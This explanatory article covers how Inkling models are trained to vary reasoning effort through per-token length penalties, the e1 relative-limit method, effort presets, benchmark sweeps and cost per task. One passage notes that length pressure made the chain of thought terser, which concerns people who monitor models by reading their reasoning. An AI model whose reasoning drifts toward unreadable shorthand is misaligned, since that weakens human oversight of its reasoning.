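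When Thinking Machines Lab trained the original Inkling, it varied the system message and the penalty for each token the model wrote between attempts. The system message, a set of instructions placed before the user's first message, specified an effort level, and lower levels had a larger penalty per token. Over many attempts, the model learned to write less when the specified effort was low and more when it was high.

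A simplified version of the reward is

reward = success − λ × tokens,

where success is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and λ is the charge per token. The lab's launch post covers the method in two sentences without a formula, and the real reward is probably more complicated, since some graders give partial credit.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model solves a certain kind of problem 50% of the time with 2K tokens, 70% with 10K and 80% with 50K. Its average rewards under three token penalties are as follows.

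| Tokens used | Success | Reward at 0.05 per thousand tokens | Reward at 0.01 | Reward at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2K | 50% | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.498 |
| 10K | 70% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 50K | 80% | −1.70 | 0.30 | 0.75 |

The 2K answer is best at the highest charge, the 10K answer at the middle charge and the 50K answer at the lowest. Going from 2K to 10K tokens uses 8K more tokens and raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if the charge is below 0.025 per thousand tokens. Going from 10K to 50K uses 40K more and adds 10 points, so the charge must be below 0.0025. More reasoning is worthwhile as long as the next thousand tokens raise the chance of success by more than the charge per thousand.

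The model has no direct access to the charge, so the system message has to indicate it. If the lab used the three charges equally often but left out the message, the average charge would be about 0.02, and the model's best policy would be to write 10K tokens every time, for an average reward of 0.50. With the message, it can choose the best length for each charge and average 0.58.

The training program applies this pressure by comparing attempts at the same problem. Suppose two attempts are both correct, but one uses 1K tokens and the other 9K. With a penalty of 0.05 per thousand tokens, their rewards are 0.95 and 0.55, so the update strongly favors the shorter one. With a penalty of 0.001, the rewards are 0.999 and 0.991, and the difference in length hardly matters. A wrong answer gets a reward below 0 with either penalty.

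The same per-token penalty can lead to very different reasoning lengths on different problems. On the egg problem, a capable model is almost certain to be right after a few dozen tokens, so further reasoning adds to the total penalty without any benefit, even at the lowest per-token penalty. In principle, then, a user can leave the effort high without getting long reasoning on easy problems.

The length penalty also made Inkling's chain of thought more concise. Over more than 30 million attempts, the model dropped words that served only grammar. In the egg problem, this might mean writing "3×12=36, −5, 31" in place of two full sentences. The lab did not reward this style and attributes it to the pressure for efficiency alone. It reports that the reasoning stayed comprehensible, and illustrates the change with a single math problem. People who monitor a model by reading its chain of thought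 have some reason to watch this trend, because the reward as described favors brevity and does not include readability.

### A limit that depends on the problem

A fixed penalty per token can teach the model to give up on difficult problems. Suppose the model needs 40K tokens to have any chance at a problem, and then solves it 60% of the time. With a penalty of 0.05 per thousand tokens, the average reward for trying is 0.6 − 2.0 = −1.4, so the model does better by giving up immediately. A user who asked for low effort might accept that, but the model also gets little practice at solving such problems efficiently.

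This objection comes from Kleinman, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *e1*. They agree that success minus the cost of tokens is the right measure of a model's value to a user, but argue against using it directly as the training reward. Their alternative sets a limit on length that depends on the problem:

reward = 1 if the answer is correct and *T* < *r* × 2.5 × *T*avg, and 0 otherwise.

*T* is the length of the attempt, *T*avg is the average length of the model's correct attempts at the same problem, and *r* is the effort level, from 0.2 to 1. The researchers add the level to the prompt as a plain sentence, such as "Let's spend 50% effort."

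For an easy problem with an average of 400 tokens, the limit is 1,000 tokens at 100% effort and 200 at 20%. For a hard problem with an average of 8,000, the limits are 20,000 and 4,000. The user doesn't have to know in advance how hard the problem is.

At 20% effort, an answer has to be less than half as long as the average correct answer among the model's 16 attempts at the same problem. This limit changes during training, falling if the model's answers get shorter. When every attempt is too long or wrong, all 16 get a reward of 0, and comparing them provides no signal for changing the model. This keeps the limit from pushing answer length toward zero.

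Kleinman and colleagues trained four models with 1.5B to 32B parameters on about 40,000 math problems. Early in training, the effort sentence made almost no difference. By the end, response length and accuracy generally rose with effort. The researchers then found how many tokens each model needed to match the accuracy it had before this training.

| Model size | Average reduction in tokens at equal accuracy |
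|---|---|
| 1.5B | 3.4 times |
| 7B | 3.0 times |
| 14B | 2.1 times |
| 32B | 2.0 times |

The 32B average leaves out MATH500, the easiest of the three math sets, because the model never regained its original accuracy on it. At full effort it scored 3 points lower, though it used 3.7 times fewer tokens. The savings shrink as the models get larger, so it is risky to expect a threefold reduction in a model the size of Inkling.

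Two of the paper's examples show how a relative limit differs from a fixed number of tokens. On an easy problem about bags of coins, the trained model answered correctly with 224 tokens at 50% effort and with 1,183 at 100%. On a harder competition problem about coloring an octagon, it used 3,503 tokens at 50% effort, about three times as many as on the coin problem at 100%, and still got the wrong answer.

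Kleinman and colleagues also compared e1 with two ways of requesting a specific length. S1 needs no special training. The software adds the word "Wait" if the model is about to finish early, and stops the model when it reaches the requested length. L1 trains the model to follow a length stated in the prompt, either as an exact target or as a maximum. In a test with 1.5B models, e1 balanced accuracy and length better than S1 at every effort level. It beat the exact version of L1 only above 60% effort, where it also had a slight advantage over the maximum version.

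The ability to vary effort carried over to other subjects, but accuracy sometimes fell. After training on math alone, the model scored higher than before on questions from the LSAT, a law school admission test, and used fewer tokens. On GPQA Diamond and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it used far fewer tokens but scored lower. Inkling's reinforcement learning covered math, code, images, audio and chat, so it was less likely to lose accuracy in this way.

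Another experiment is more relevant to Inkling because it tested a penalty per token. The researchers told a 1.5B model that a correct answer was worth between 1 and 5 points and divided the penalty by that number. With a base penalty of 0.1 per thousand tokens, answers became shorter, but the number of points did not affect their length. With a base penalty of 1 per thousand, the number of points did affect length, but only within a narrow range. Answers then averaged fewer than 2,000 tokens on every test set, and accuracy dropped. At that penalty, a one-point answer of 1,000 tokens gets no reward even if it is correct. When the researchers kept the points but went back to the relative limit, the points successfully controlled answer length.

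A per-token penalty can therefore fail if the lab picks the wrong values. Inkling's effort setting does change its results, so the experiment shows a risk of the method rather than a fault in Inkling. The experiment used a small model and a fivefold range of penalties. A lab with more computing power can try a wider range and adjust the penalties until the effort levels separate properly.

### Setting the effort level

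In Thinking Machines Lab's *Thinking effort*, a guide for developers who use the original Inkling, effort is any number from 0.0 up to but not including 1.0. The default is 0.9. The guide also lists named presets as starting points:

| Preset | Effort |
|---|---|
| none | 0.0 |
| minimal | 0.01 |
| low | 0.3 |
| medium | 0.6 |
| high (default) | 0.9 |
| xhigh | 0.99 |

The developer passes the effort level as a number to the software that converts the conversation into tokens. That software writes the level in a system message before the first user message. Later tokens can attend to this message as they can to any other text in the context.

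The effort message comes first, so the keys and values of all later tokens depend on it. If the software rewrites the message in the middle of a conversation, the server can't reuse the cache for anything after it. For an AI agent with 60,000 tokens of history, the server would have to process them all again. It is usually better to choose a level at the start, or to change it when a new task begins.

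A setting of 0.0 discourages reasoning but doesn't forbid it, so the model may still write out a few steps before answering. The lab says higher values encourage more reasoning but don't guarantee a longer or more accurate answer in any one case.

The effort numbers are also not percentages. Nothing in the guide suggests that the model writes two thirds as much at 0.6 as at 0.9. Kleinman and colleagues had to calibrate their own scale after training, using 45 sample problems, before a request for half the tokens produced roughly half, and the result was still off by 11% on average.

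The presets are also unevenly spaced, with two of the six in the top tenth of the scale. This may be because the penalty per token in training was proportional to the distance from 1, so that a token at 0.99 was penalized a tenth as much as one at 0.9. This is a guess, but it would also explain why the scale stops just short of 1, where there would be no penalty.

The preset names can mean different things in different software. Hugging Face gives medium as 0.7 instead of 0.6, and its software also has a level called max. Thinking Machines Lab warns that services compatible with OpenAI's or Anthropic's interfaces may also translate the names differently, so anyone reproducing a result should record the numeric effort value.

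Hugging Face tried the original Inkling on five questions about photographs at three effort levels. The table gives the number of tokens in each answer.

| Question | Medium | High | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interactions | 1,893 | 2,367 | 3,688 |
| Physics | 1,357 | 3,323 | 3,314 |
| Physics, in Turkish | 1,435 | 2,129 | 3,162 |
| Bar exam | 1,117 | 2,137 | 1,676 |
| Infographic | 1,378 (wrong) | 3,859 | 6,000 (cut off) |

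On average, the model wrote almost twice as much at high effort as at medium. Length changed less consistently from high to max, where the bar exam answer got shorter and the first physics answer stayed about the same length. One attempt per cell is too few to tell whether this is chance. Four of the five questions were also easy enough to need only medium effort.

Hugging Face also tested the model with questions about audio recordings. The model got one logic question wrong at the lowest effort and right at medium, but it correctly answered simple questions about what a speaker had said even at the lowest effort. The testers concluded that more effort improves reasoning but not audio perception.

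The lab advises developers who fine-tune the model to generate example answers at one effort level and train with the same level in the system message. If a developer generated brief answers at 0.3 but trained on them with the default of 0.9, the model would learn to answer briefly at 0.9, and the developer would lose some of the control that reinforcement learning had created. When it wrote the guide, the lab planned to provide further instructions for training at several levels together.

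### How effort differs from other controls

A token limit, often called max_tokens, stops the model after a fixed number of tokens, whether or not it has finished. On Hugging Face's infographic question, the model answered correctly with 3,859 tokens at high effort, but at max effort it reached the 6,000-token limit before giving an answer. Hugging Face's own sample code sets a limit of 2,000 tokens, which would have cut off the model's responses to all five image questions at high effort.

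A user who wants shorter answers should therefore lower the effort and keep the token limit as a safeguard against runaway costs. In the invented example, the model writes 50K tokens at the lowest charge, so a 10K limit would cut it off before it could answer. At a lower effort, it would have used the same 10K tokens and succeeded 70% of the time.

Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. The software divides the model's scores for the possible next tokens by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73% at a temperature of 1 and 88% at 0.5. Temperature doesn't set the reasoning effort, but the randomness means that two runs at the same effort can differ in length and result, so a fair test of effort needs many runs. With 100 independent tasks and a true success rate of 60%, chance alone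 typically moves the score by about 5 points.

Switching to another model changes how much computation each token takes. At 2 operations per active parameter for each token, Inkling-Small can generate about 34,000 tokens with the computation Inkling needs for 10,000. Raschka notes that an effort setting lets a developer trade output length against performance without maintaining separate versions of a model. Changing the setting doesn't change how much memory the weights take up, so Inkling still needs hardware for 975B parameters at low effort.

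Thinking Machines Lab built looping into Inkling 2 Mini. Looping adds the same computation within each token, whatever the question, whereas a higher effort setting makes the model generate more tokens, which people can read.

Product menus sometimes combine effort with other features, so a higher setting doesn't always make a single model reason longer. OpenAI's Ultra setting for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, uses about the same effort as Max but divides the work among four subagents to finish sooner.

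### Effort sweeps in the first generation

An effort sweep runs the same benchmark at several effort levels and plots the score against the number of tokens or the amount of computation. An ordinary benchmark result is a single point on the resulting curve. Nearly all of Inkling's headline scores were measured at an effort of 0.99, so a customer who keeps the default of 0.9 may not get exactly the same results.

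Thinking Machines Lab published sweeps on three benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 2.1 tests whether an AI agent can complete tasks on the command line. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has difficult academic questions, and the lab used only those without images. IFBench tests whether a model follows detailed instructions about its answer. The table compares the original Inkling's scores at 0.99 with those of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

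| Benchmark | Inkling at 0.99 | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 63.8% | 56.4% |
| HLE, text only | 29.7% | 26.6% |
| IFBench | 79.8% | 81.4% |

The lab's main claim about efficiency is that Inkling reaches Nemotron's score on Terminal-Bench with one third as many tokens. Since Inkling scores 7 points higher than Nemotron at 0.99, the match must come at a lower effort. Inkling also has fewer active parameters, 41B against 55B, so by the usual estimate it needs only about a quarter of the arithmetic:

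(1/3) × (41/55) ≈ 0.25.

This is a large difference, but the comparison favors Inkling. The lab plotted Inkling at many effort levels and the other models only at their default settings. If Nemotron could get almost the same score with half the tokens, the chart would not show it. The two models also use different tokenizers, so their token counts aren't exactly comparable.

Raschka also cautions that Inkling's Terminal-Bench result comes from the lab's own harness, the software that lets a model run commands and read their output, while several scores for other models come from outside reports. This makes small differences between the scores hard to interpret. He calls the token saving useful but notes that it doesn't show how fast the models would run in practice. Measuring that would require testing them on the same hardware with the same number format, batch size and division of experts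 among GPUs.

The claim also covers only one of the three benchmarks. On IFBench, Inkling at effort 0.99 scores slightly below Nemotron, so there may be no effort level where their scores match.

For Inkling-Small, Thinking Machines Lab repeated the sweeps from minimal to xhigh effort and plotted both models against computation instead of tokens. It counted the usual two operations per active parameter for each token written. By this count, a 10,000-token answer takes 820 trillion operations with Inkling and 240 trillion with Inkling-Small. The count leaves out processing the input and comparing tokens with earlier ones, so the chart understates computation more for long agent tasks than for short questions.

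On HLE, Inkling-Small's best score was 31.6%, compared with 29.7% for Inkling, and the smaller model scored higher at every amount of computation. Part of this advantage arises because the chart plots scores against computation. Inkling-Small can write 3.4 times as many tokens for the same computation, so its curve would be higher wherever more reasoning helps, even if the two models were equally good at every length. This doesn't explain its higher best score unless it also wrote more tokens than Inkling to reach it.

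Other results at maximum effort suggest that Inkling-Small often writes less than Inkling. On GDPval-AA v2, a set of professional tasks, it was rated 1,269 using 23,000 tokens per task, while Inkling was rated 1,238 using 28,600. On τ³-Banking, a bank customer-service test, Inkling-Small used 5,100 tokens per task to Inkling's 8,400 but succeeded only 15.5% of the time, against 23.7%. That is about 33,000 tokens per solved task for Inkling-Small and 35,000 for Inkling, so the smaller model used only slightly fewer tokens per success, though each of its tokens is cheaper.

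The useful range of effort also varies by benchmark. The lab's computation axis is labeled up to 5,000 trillion operations for Terminal-Bench and HLE, but only up to 500 trillion (about 6,000 tokens for the original Inkling) for IFBench. Following an instruction about format takes less reasoning than repairing a program, so a user with simple requests may get close to the best result at a low setting.

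### Choosing a level

Users can also apply the training formula as a rough guide, by setting the charge λ to the price of a token divided by the value of a correct answer. Suppose tokens cost $4 per million, or $0.004 per thousand. If a correct answer is worth 40 cents, the charge is 0.01 per thousand tokens, and the 10K-token answer in the invented example is best. At $4, the charge falls to 0.001, and the 50K answer is best. At 8 cents, it rises to 0.05, and the 2K answer is best, even though it has only a 50% chance of being correct.

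The penalty can also include waiting time. Kleinman and colleagues tested this on math exams, penalizing time more heavily where students get less of it per question. They allowed 12 minutes per problem on the AIME, 3 minutes on the easier AMC and about 1 minute on MATH500. The best number of tokens differed greatly between the exams, but the best effort level was similar for all three. This supports setting effort by how much the user cares about accuracy and letting the model adjust the length to the difficulty. However, the result depends on the relative effort scale they used, and Inkling's scale may behave differently.

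When a program can check the answer, starting at low effort can use fewer tokens. In the invented example, a first attempt with 2K tokens succeeds half the time. If the user repeats only the failures with 50K tokens, the average is 2K + 0.5 × 50K = 27K tokens per problem, a little over half of the 50K used by always starting with the long attempt. The overall success rate is at least as high, because every problem the long attempt would have solved still gets solved. This works for code with good unit tests, but not for an essay or a medical question, where a wrong answer may go unnoticed.

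### What is known about effort in Inkling 2 Small

The scale from 0 to 1, the presets and the default of 0.9 come from the lab's guide for the original Inkling, written before Inkling 2 Small came out. The training method comes from the original Inkling's launch post, and the sweeps cover only the two first-generation models.

Thinking Machines Lab lists variable effort as a feature of Inkling 2 Small and describes a single large, unified run of reinforcement learning. The original Inkling had two long runs. The lab may well have varied the system message and the penalty per token in the new run too, since the method had already worked, but this is inferred from the earlier model.

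Even if the method and the scale are the same, the same effort number may not produce the same amount of reasoning in both models. The lab reports that the new model considers changes to code more carefully and verifies its work without being asked, both of which use tokens. If the AI grader used for many of its coding tasks rewarded careful checking, it would have counteracted any penalty for length.

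The new tokenizer also complicates comparisons. If the charge per token stayed the same, the total charge for the same Korean reasoning would be about 31% higher than in Inkling-Small, based on Park's count for Korean text.

Inkling 2 Small wrote much more per task than Inkling-Small in tests by Artificial Analysis. A developer who moves an application from Inkling-Small to Inkling 2 Small may therefore have to raise its token limits, and should run a new sweep of effort settings on a sample of real tasks before reusing the old setting.

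## What a finished task costs compared with the first generation

People often call a model cheap because it has few active parameters. They reason that such a model does little arithmetic per token, so a provider can sell its tokens at a low price, and customers therefore pay little for the work they get done with them.

The first step holds almost by definition, since the arithmetic per token is about two operations per active parameter. The second holds roughly for the Inkling models. The third depends on how many tokens a task takes, and Inkling 2 Small uses many more than Inkling-Small. Its tokens cost no more, but Artificial Analysis measured almost six times the cost per task, along with a much higher score.

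### Token prices

Providers charge separately for input, cached input (whose keys and values the server has kept from an earlier request) and output. Thinking Machines Lab charges the following prices per million tokens.

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | Output price per billion active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small | $0.30 | $0.03 | $1.00 | 5.9 cents |
| Inkling-Small | $0.30 | about $0.06 | $1.20 | 10.0 cents |
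| Inkling | $1.00 | about $0.16 | $4.05 | 9.9 cents |
| Inkling 2 Mini | $0.15 | $0.015 | $0.50 | 9.3 cents |

The cached prices for the first generation follow from a blended price. Artificial Analysis gives $0.72 for the original Inkling, assuming seven cached tokens and two other input tokens for every output token. If *c* is the cached price, then

(7*c* + 2 × 1.00 + 4.05) / 10 = 0.72,

so *c* is about $0.16. The same calculation with a blended price of $0.22 gives about $0.06 for Inkling-Small. The last column uses Mini's 5.4B parameter activations.

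For three of the four models, output prices are nearly proportional to active parameters, as expected. Inkling 2 Small is the exception. It does 42% more arithmetic per token than Inkling-Small, but its output costs 17% less. Its 4-bit weights may make it cheaper to serve, or the lab may simply have chosen a low price for a new model.

The cost of a text also depends on the tokenizer, and Inkling 2 Small needs about 31% more tokens than Inkling-Small for the same Korean text. Park applied this difference to Tinker's prices and found that the new model costs more for training and for serverless inference (running the model without renting a server), but still less for processing and generating text through the training API. At the output prices in the table, a Korean passage that costs $1.20 with Inkling-Small would cost about $1.31 with Inkling 2 Small.

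### What the higher score consists of

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines nine benchmarks into one score. Knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each make up a quarter of it. On version 5.0.1, Inkling 2 Small scores 31 and Inkling-Small scores 13.

These version 5 scores are not comparable with the version 4.1 scores from the summer, when Thinking Machines Lab listed 40 for Inkling-Small and 41 for Inkling. Version 5 has harder benchmarks, and both older models dropped to the low teens on it, so a second-generation score lower than those summer figures does not mean the newer model is worse.

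Artificial Analysis publishes the weight of each benchmark, which makes it possible to trace most of the 18-point gain.

| Benchmark | Weight | Inkling-Small | Inkling 2 Small | Index points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | 912 Elo | 1,527 Elo | 4.6 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 5% | 25% | 3.0 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 5% | 46% | 2.1 |
| AA-Omniscience | 15% | accuracy 32%, hallucination 61% | accuracy 34%, hallucination 27% | 1.9 |
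| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 12% | 29% | 1.7 |

The remaining 4 to 5 points come from two command-line benchmarks, a physics test and a test of reading long PDFs.

The largest contribution comes from AA-Briefcase, in which an agent works through business projects with thousands of source files and produces spreadsheets, presentations and memos. AA-Briefcase uses Elo, a rating based on head-to-head comparisons. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 615 points means winning about 97% of them. The index converts the rating to a score between 0 and 1 by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. Inkling 2 Small also met 50% of the graders' requirements, compared with 20% for Inkling-Small.

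AutomationBench-AA has 657 office tasks in simulated versions of programs such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. Each task has goals and guardrails, and an agent that breaks any guardrail gets zero for the task. The rise in score from 5% to 46% is the largest in percentage points, but the benchmark has a small weight.

FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, has 132 tasks in real open-source projects and grades each change on whether a maintainer would accept it. Inkling 2 Small scores 25%, more than twice the 11% that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores at medium effort. Thinking Machines Lab also lists three open-weight models, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at 28.5%, Kimi K3 at 17.3% and GLM-5.3-Flash at 14.2%.

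The order reverses on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Inkling 2 Small scores 13% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 30%. The benchmark has 66 command-line tasks in areas such as system administration, data processing and security, and an attempt counts only if it passes every test. With so few tasks, chance could move the score by about 4 points, much less than the 17-point gap.

Training may explain part of the difference. The lab used an AI grader to judge how the model approached many of its coding tasks, and FrontierCode also grades with a rubric in addition to tests. Good judgment about code helps less on a task such as repairing a server. Park points out that the Terminal-Bench 4.0 result is one of 17 rows in the model card that are missing from the launch announcement. GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash both did better than Inkling 2 Small on that benchmark and on SWE-bench Verified, an older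 coding test.

### Where the money goes

Inkling 2 Small generates about 150K output tokens per task, about 4.1 times as many as Inkling-Small's 37K. Each token takes 1.4 times as much arithmetic, so output compute rises by a factor of about 5.7. The cost per task rises from $0.20 to $1.18, a factor of 5.9.

Output tokens account for only $0.15 of the $1.18 task cost (150K tokens at $1 per million). The other $1.03 must come from input and cached tokens, so neither of the two factors explains the other, even though they are close.

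This subtraction works only if Artificial Analysis averages tokens and costs in the same way. Artificial Analysis defines cost per task as a weighted average, which can be written as

cost per task = Σ *w*ᵢ (*p*₁ *I*ᵢ + *p*₂ *C*ᵢ + *p*₃ *O*ᵢ).

Here *w*ᵢ is the weight of benchmark *i*; *I*ᵢ, *C*ᵢ and *O*ᵢ are its average numbers of input, cached and output tokens per task; and *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the corresponding prices. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* also describes output tokens per task as a weighted average. The output part of the cost is therefore the output price times the published average, so the $0.15 figure remains correct.

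Weighting more than triples Inkling-Small's average token count. The index involves about 6,250 attempts, counting repeats, and almost half are short factual questions from AA-Omniscience. At the setting that scores 13, the model wrote 71.6 million tokens in total, or about 11K per attempt in a plain average. The published average is 37K because long agent tasks have 60% of the weight but make up only a quarter of the attempts. Artificial Analysis (2026) used plain averages when it introduced the per-task figures in June, so the older figures can't be compared with the new ones.

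The table applies the same breakdown to all four models. The token count for the original Inkling is an estimate, explained further below.

| | Inkling 2 Small | Inkling-Small | Inkling | Inkling 2 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index score | 31 | 13 | 12 | 20 |
| Output tokens per task | 150K | 37K | about 41K | 152K |
| Cost of output | $0.15 | $0.04 | about $0.17 | $0.08 |
| Cost of input and cached tokens | $1.03 | $0.16 | about $1.18 | $0.51 |
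| Total cost per task | $1.18 | $0.20 | $1.35 | $0.59 |
| Output compute (trillion operations) | 5,100 | 890 | about 3,400 | 1,600 |

A finished task costs 98 cents more with Inkling 2 Small than with Inkling-Small, with about 87 cents of the increase coming from input and 11 from output. The lab charges the same for new input with both models and less for cached input with the newer one, so the number of input tokens must have grown faster than their cost.

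Agents use so much input because the software sends the model the whole history of the task at every step. Suppose an agent starts with a 10K-token prompt and each step adds 2K tokens of commands, results and reasoning. Over 50 steps, the model receives about 3 million input tokens. Over 100 steps, it receives about 11 million. Doubling the steps here multiplies the input by about 3.7 because each request is longer than the one before.

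In the index's two command-line benchmarks, the software never shortens or summarizes this history. It allows up to 500 steps in Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 1,000 in its science counterpart. Inkling 2 Small checks its own work without being asked, which takes extra steps, and each step adds the cost of processing the full history again.

A few very long runs can account for most of the cost. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the original Inkling averaged 81 turns per AA-Briefcase task, among the highest of any model, while its median was 49.

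Caching reduces the effect, since Inkling 2 Small's cached tokens cost a tenth as much as new ones. The $1.03 would pay for 3.4 million input tokens if none were cached, about 18 million if 90% were, and 34 million if all were. Artificial Analysis calculates the cost from live measurements of each model's typical cache hit rate, not the rate during the test. If the rate fell from 90% to 70%, the cost per task would rise from $1.18 to about $2.16, even if the model, its output and the 18 million input tokens stayed the same.

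Output compute also excludes the work of processing input. If 90% of the 18 million input tokens were cached, the server would still have to process 1.8 million new ones per task, 12 times as many as the model writes. Prefill uses the hardware more efficiently than decoding does, but it would still account for most of the arithmetic.

### Cost per success

The cost per task covers every attempt, including those that fail. The cost per successful task is therefore the cost per task divided by the success rate.

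Inkling 2 Small costs 5.9 times as much per attempt as Inkling-Small, so it is cheaper per success wherever it succeeds more than 5.9 times as often. Its score is about 9 times as high on AutomationBench-AA, 5 times as high on FrontierCode, and 2.4 times as high on HLE-Diamond. It would therefore cost less per success for office automation, about the same for difficult coding, and more for hard academic questions.

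This is a rough guide because it applies the average cost ratio to each benchmark. The true ratio surely varies, particularly for HLE-Diamond, where the model answers in one turn and has no long history to resend. The AutomationBench and FrontierCode scores also include partial credit.

Running Inkling-Small six times for the same money would probably not match Inkling 2 Small on FrontierCode. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in six would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%, which would match Inkling 2 Small. But attempts at the same task are far from independent, because a model usually fails every time at a task beyond its ability. The customer would also need a reliable way to recognize a successful result.

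### The break-even with the original Inkling

Inkling 2 Small has far fewer active parameters than the original Inkling, so it can write more and still do less arithmetic. If the new model writes *T*₂ tokens and the old one *T*₁, its output compute is lower when

17 × *T*₂ < 41 × *T*₁, or *T*₂ / *T*₁ < 41/17 ≈ 2.4.

Inkling 2 Small would use less output compute than Inkling-Small only if it wrote less than 12/17 (about 0.7) as many tokens, but it writes four times as many.

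For the original Inkling, Artificial Analysis reports a score of 12 at the xhigh effort setting, a cost of $1.35 per task and 80.3 million output tokens over the whole index. To compare this with 150K tokens per task, the total has to be converted into a weighted average. Inkling-Small provides a conversion rate, since its 71.6 million tokens correspond to 37K per task. At that rate, Inkling writes

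37K × 80.3 / 71.6 ≈ 41K tokens per task.

Inkling 2 Small then writes about 3.6 times as many, well above the limit of 2.4, and uses about 50% more output compute.

The estimate assumes that the two first-generation models distribute their tokens across the benchmarks in similar proportions, which they didn't always do in the summer. At maximum effort, Inkling wrote more tokens per task than Inkling-Small on AA-Briefcase (52K versus 29K) but fewer on the physics problems of CritPt (79K versus 101K). Even so, Inkling would have to average 62K tokens per task to reach the break-even point, 50% more than the estimate.

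Inkling 2 Small's total cost is 13% lower than Inkling's, at $1.18 against $1.35. It writes 3.6 times as many tokens, but Inkling's output price per token is 4.05 times as high, so Inkling 2 Small's output is still slightly cheaper.

Customers using the original Inkling for agent work have good reason to switch to Inkling 2 Small, which scores 31 instead of 12 and costs slightly less. Artificial Analysis marks Inkling-Small as deprecated and suggests Inkling 2 Small in its place, but switching could raise the bill without improving the result for requests that Inkling-Small already handles well.

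### Models with similar scores

Compared with other companies' models at about the same score, Inkling 2 Small looks much cheaper.

| Model and effort | Output tokens per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small | 150K | $1.18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 99K | $7.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, medium | 31K | $10.02 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 writes about a fifth as many tokens but costs 8.5 times as much. The low token price outweighs the long outputs here, so the argument that fewer active parameters make a task cheaper reaches the right conclusion. However, Anthropic and Google don't tie their prices to a published parameter count, so the gap could reflect their margins as much as the cost of computing.

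At its max setting, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scores 28, three points below Inkling 2 Small, and costs $0.15 per task, about an eighth as much, according to Artificial Analysis. Someone might still pay more for Inkling 2 Small to be able to download the weights or train the model further, for example.

Inkling 2 Mini has the fewest active parameters of the four models and the lowest token prices, yet it costs three times as much per task as Inkling-Small. It generates four times as many output tokens, and its input costs even more. It also scores 7 points higher, so it isn't worse value, but a buyer would have expected a lower bill from its parameter count.

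The problem is not specific to sparse models. The Decoder's *Claude Sonnet 5 continues Anthropic's pattern of hiding price increases* compared two Anthropic models from earlier in 2026. Sonnet 5's input and output tokens cost 40% less than those of the larger Opus 4.8, but an average index task cost $2.29 with Sonnet 5, compared with about $1.97 with Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) found that the model produced about 40% more output tokens than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, and took about three times as many turns in agent tasks. As with Inkling 2 Small, the extra turns add input costs that a comparison of output tokens would miss.

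### The effort level behind the numbers

All these results depend on how much reasoning the testers asked for. Artificial Analysis labels the Claude and Gemini results with an effort level but gives none for Inkling 2 Small. Thinking Machines Lab ran its own tests of Inkling-Small at an effort level of 0.99, near the top of the scale. The 150K tokens per task suggest but don't prove that Inkling 2 Small also ran at a high setting.

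Two settings are available for each of the first-generation models. Artificial Analysis calls Inkling-Small's higher setting simply "reasoning".

| Model and setting | Index score | Total output tokens | Minutes per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling, high | 11 | 38.3M | 3.8 | – |
| Inkling, xhigh | 12 | 80.3M | 9.0 | $1.35 |
| Inkling-Small, high | 10 | 31.0M | 1.7 | $0.06 |
| Inkling-Small, reasoning | 13 | 71.6M | 4.4 | $0.20 |

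Inkling 2 Small costs six times as much per task as Inkling-Small does at its higher effort setting. It costs 19 times as much as Inkling-Small does at its default setting, high, which costs $0.0614 per task. The cost ratio between the two models therefore depends on the effort settings compared.

Lowering the effort also cuts cost by more than it cuts output tokens. Going from the higher setting to high reduced Inkling-Small's output tokens by a factor of 2.3 and its cost by a factor of 3.3. Output is only about a fifth of the cost in the earlier breakdown, so input must have fallen too. Less reasoning leaves a shorter history to resend, and the agent may also take fewer steps or give up sooner.

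For the original Inkling, the xhigh setting more than doubles the output and adds one point to the score. If Inkling 2 Small's scores also level off at high effort, a customer could lower the effort and halve the cost with little loss. If its higher scores depend on long reasoning and repeated checking, the same change could undo much of the improvement. Comparing the two models at one setting each doesn't show which is the case.

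Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 at several effort levels on GDPval-AA v2. From low to max effort, its output grew about eightfold and its rating rose by 407 Elo points. The same model could therefore appear economical or wasteful beside a competitor, depending on the effort level tested.

A fair comparison would run Inkling 2 Small at several effort levels on the same index and record the score, tokens and full cost at each. This would show whether Inkling 2 Small at low effort outscores Inkling-Small at its higher setting for 20 cents per task. To reach that price, its cost would have to fall by 83%, with most of the savings coming from input. Inkling-Small did not reach a score of 31 at any setting tested.

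### Prices and the provider's costs

Cost per task measures what the customer pays. Thinking Machines Lab released the weights, so other companies can sell access to the same model at their own prices. ModelIndex listed five of these companies on 13 November. The last column estimates the cost of an average index task, assuming the 18 million input tokens and 90% cache hit rate from the earlier example.

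| Host | Input | Cached input | Output | Estimated cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrimeIntellect | $0.15 | $0.03 | $0.50 | $0.83 |
| Modal, Together | $0.30 | $0.03 | $1.00 | $1.18 |
| Nebius | $0.30 | $0.06 | $1.00 | $1.67 |
| Cloudflare | $0.30 | $0.10 | $1.00 | $2.32 |

Four of the five providers charge the same for input and output, but the task would cost almost twice as much with Cloudflare as with Modal because the agent's history is mostly cached tokens. For agent work, the cached-token price and the actual cache hit rate deserve more attention than the output price that providers usually advertise.

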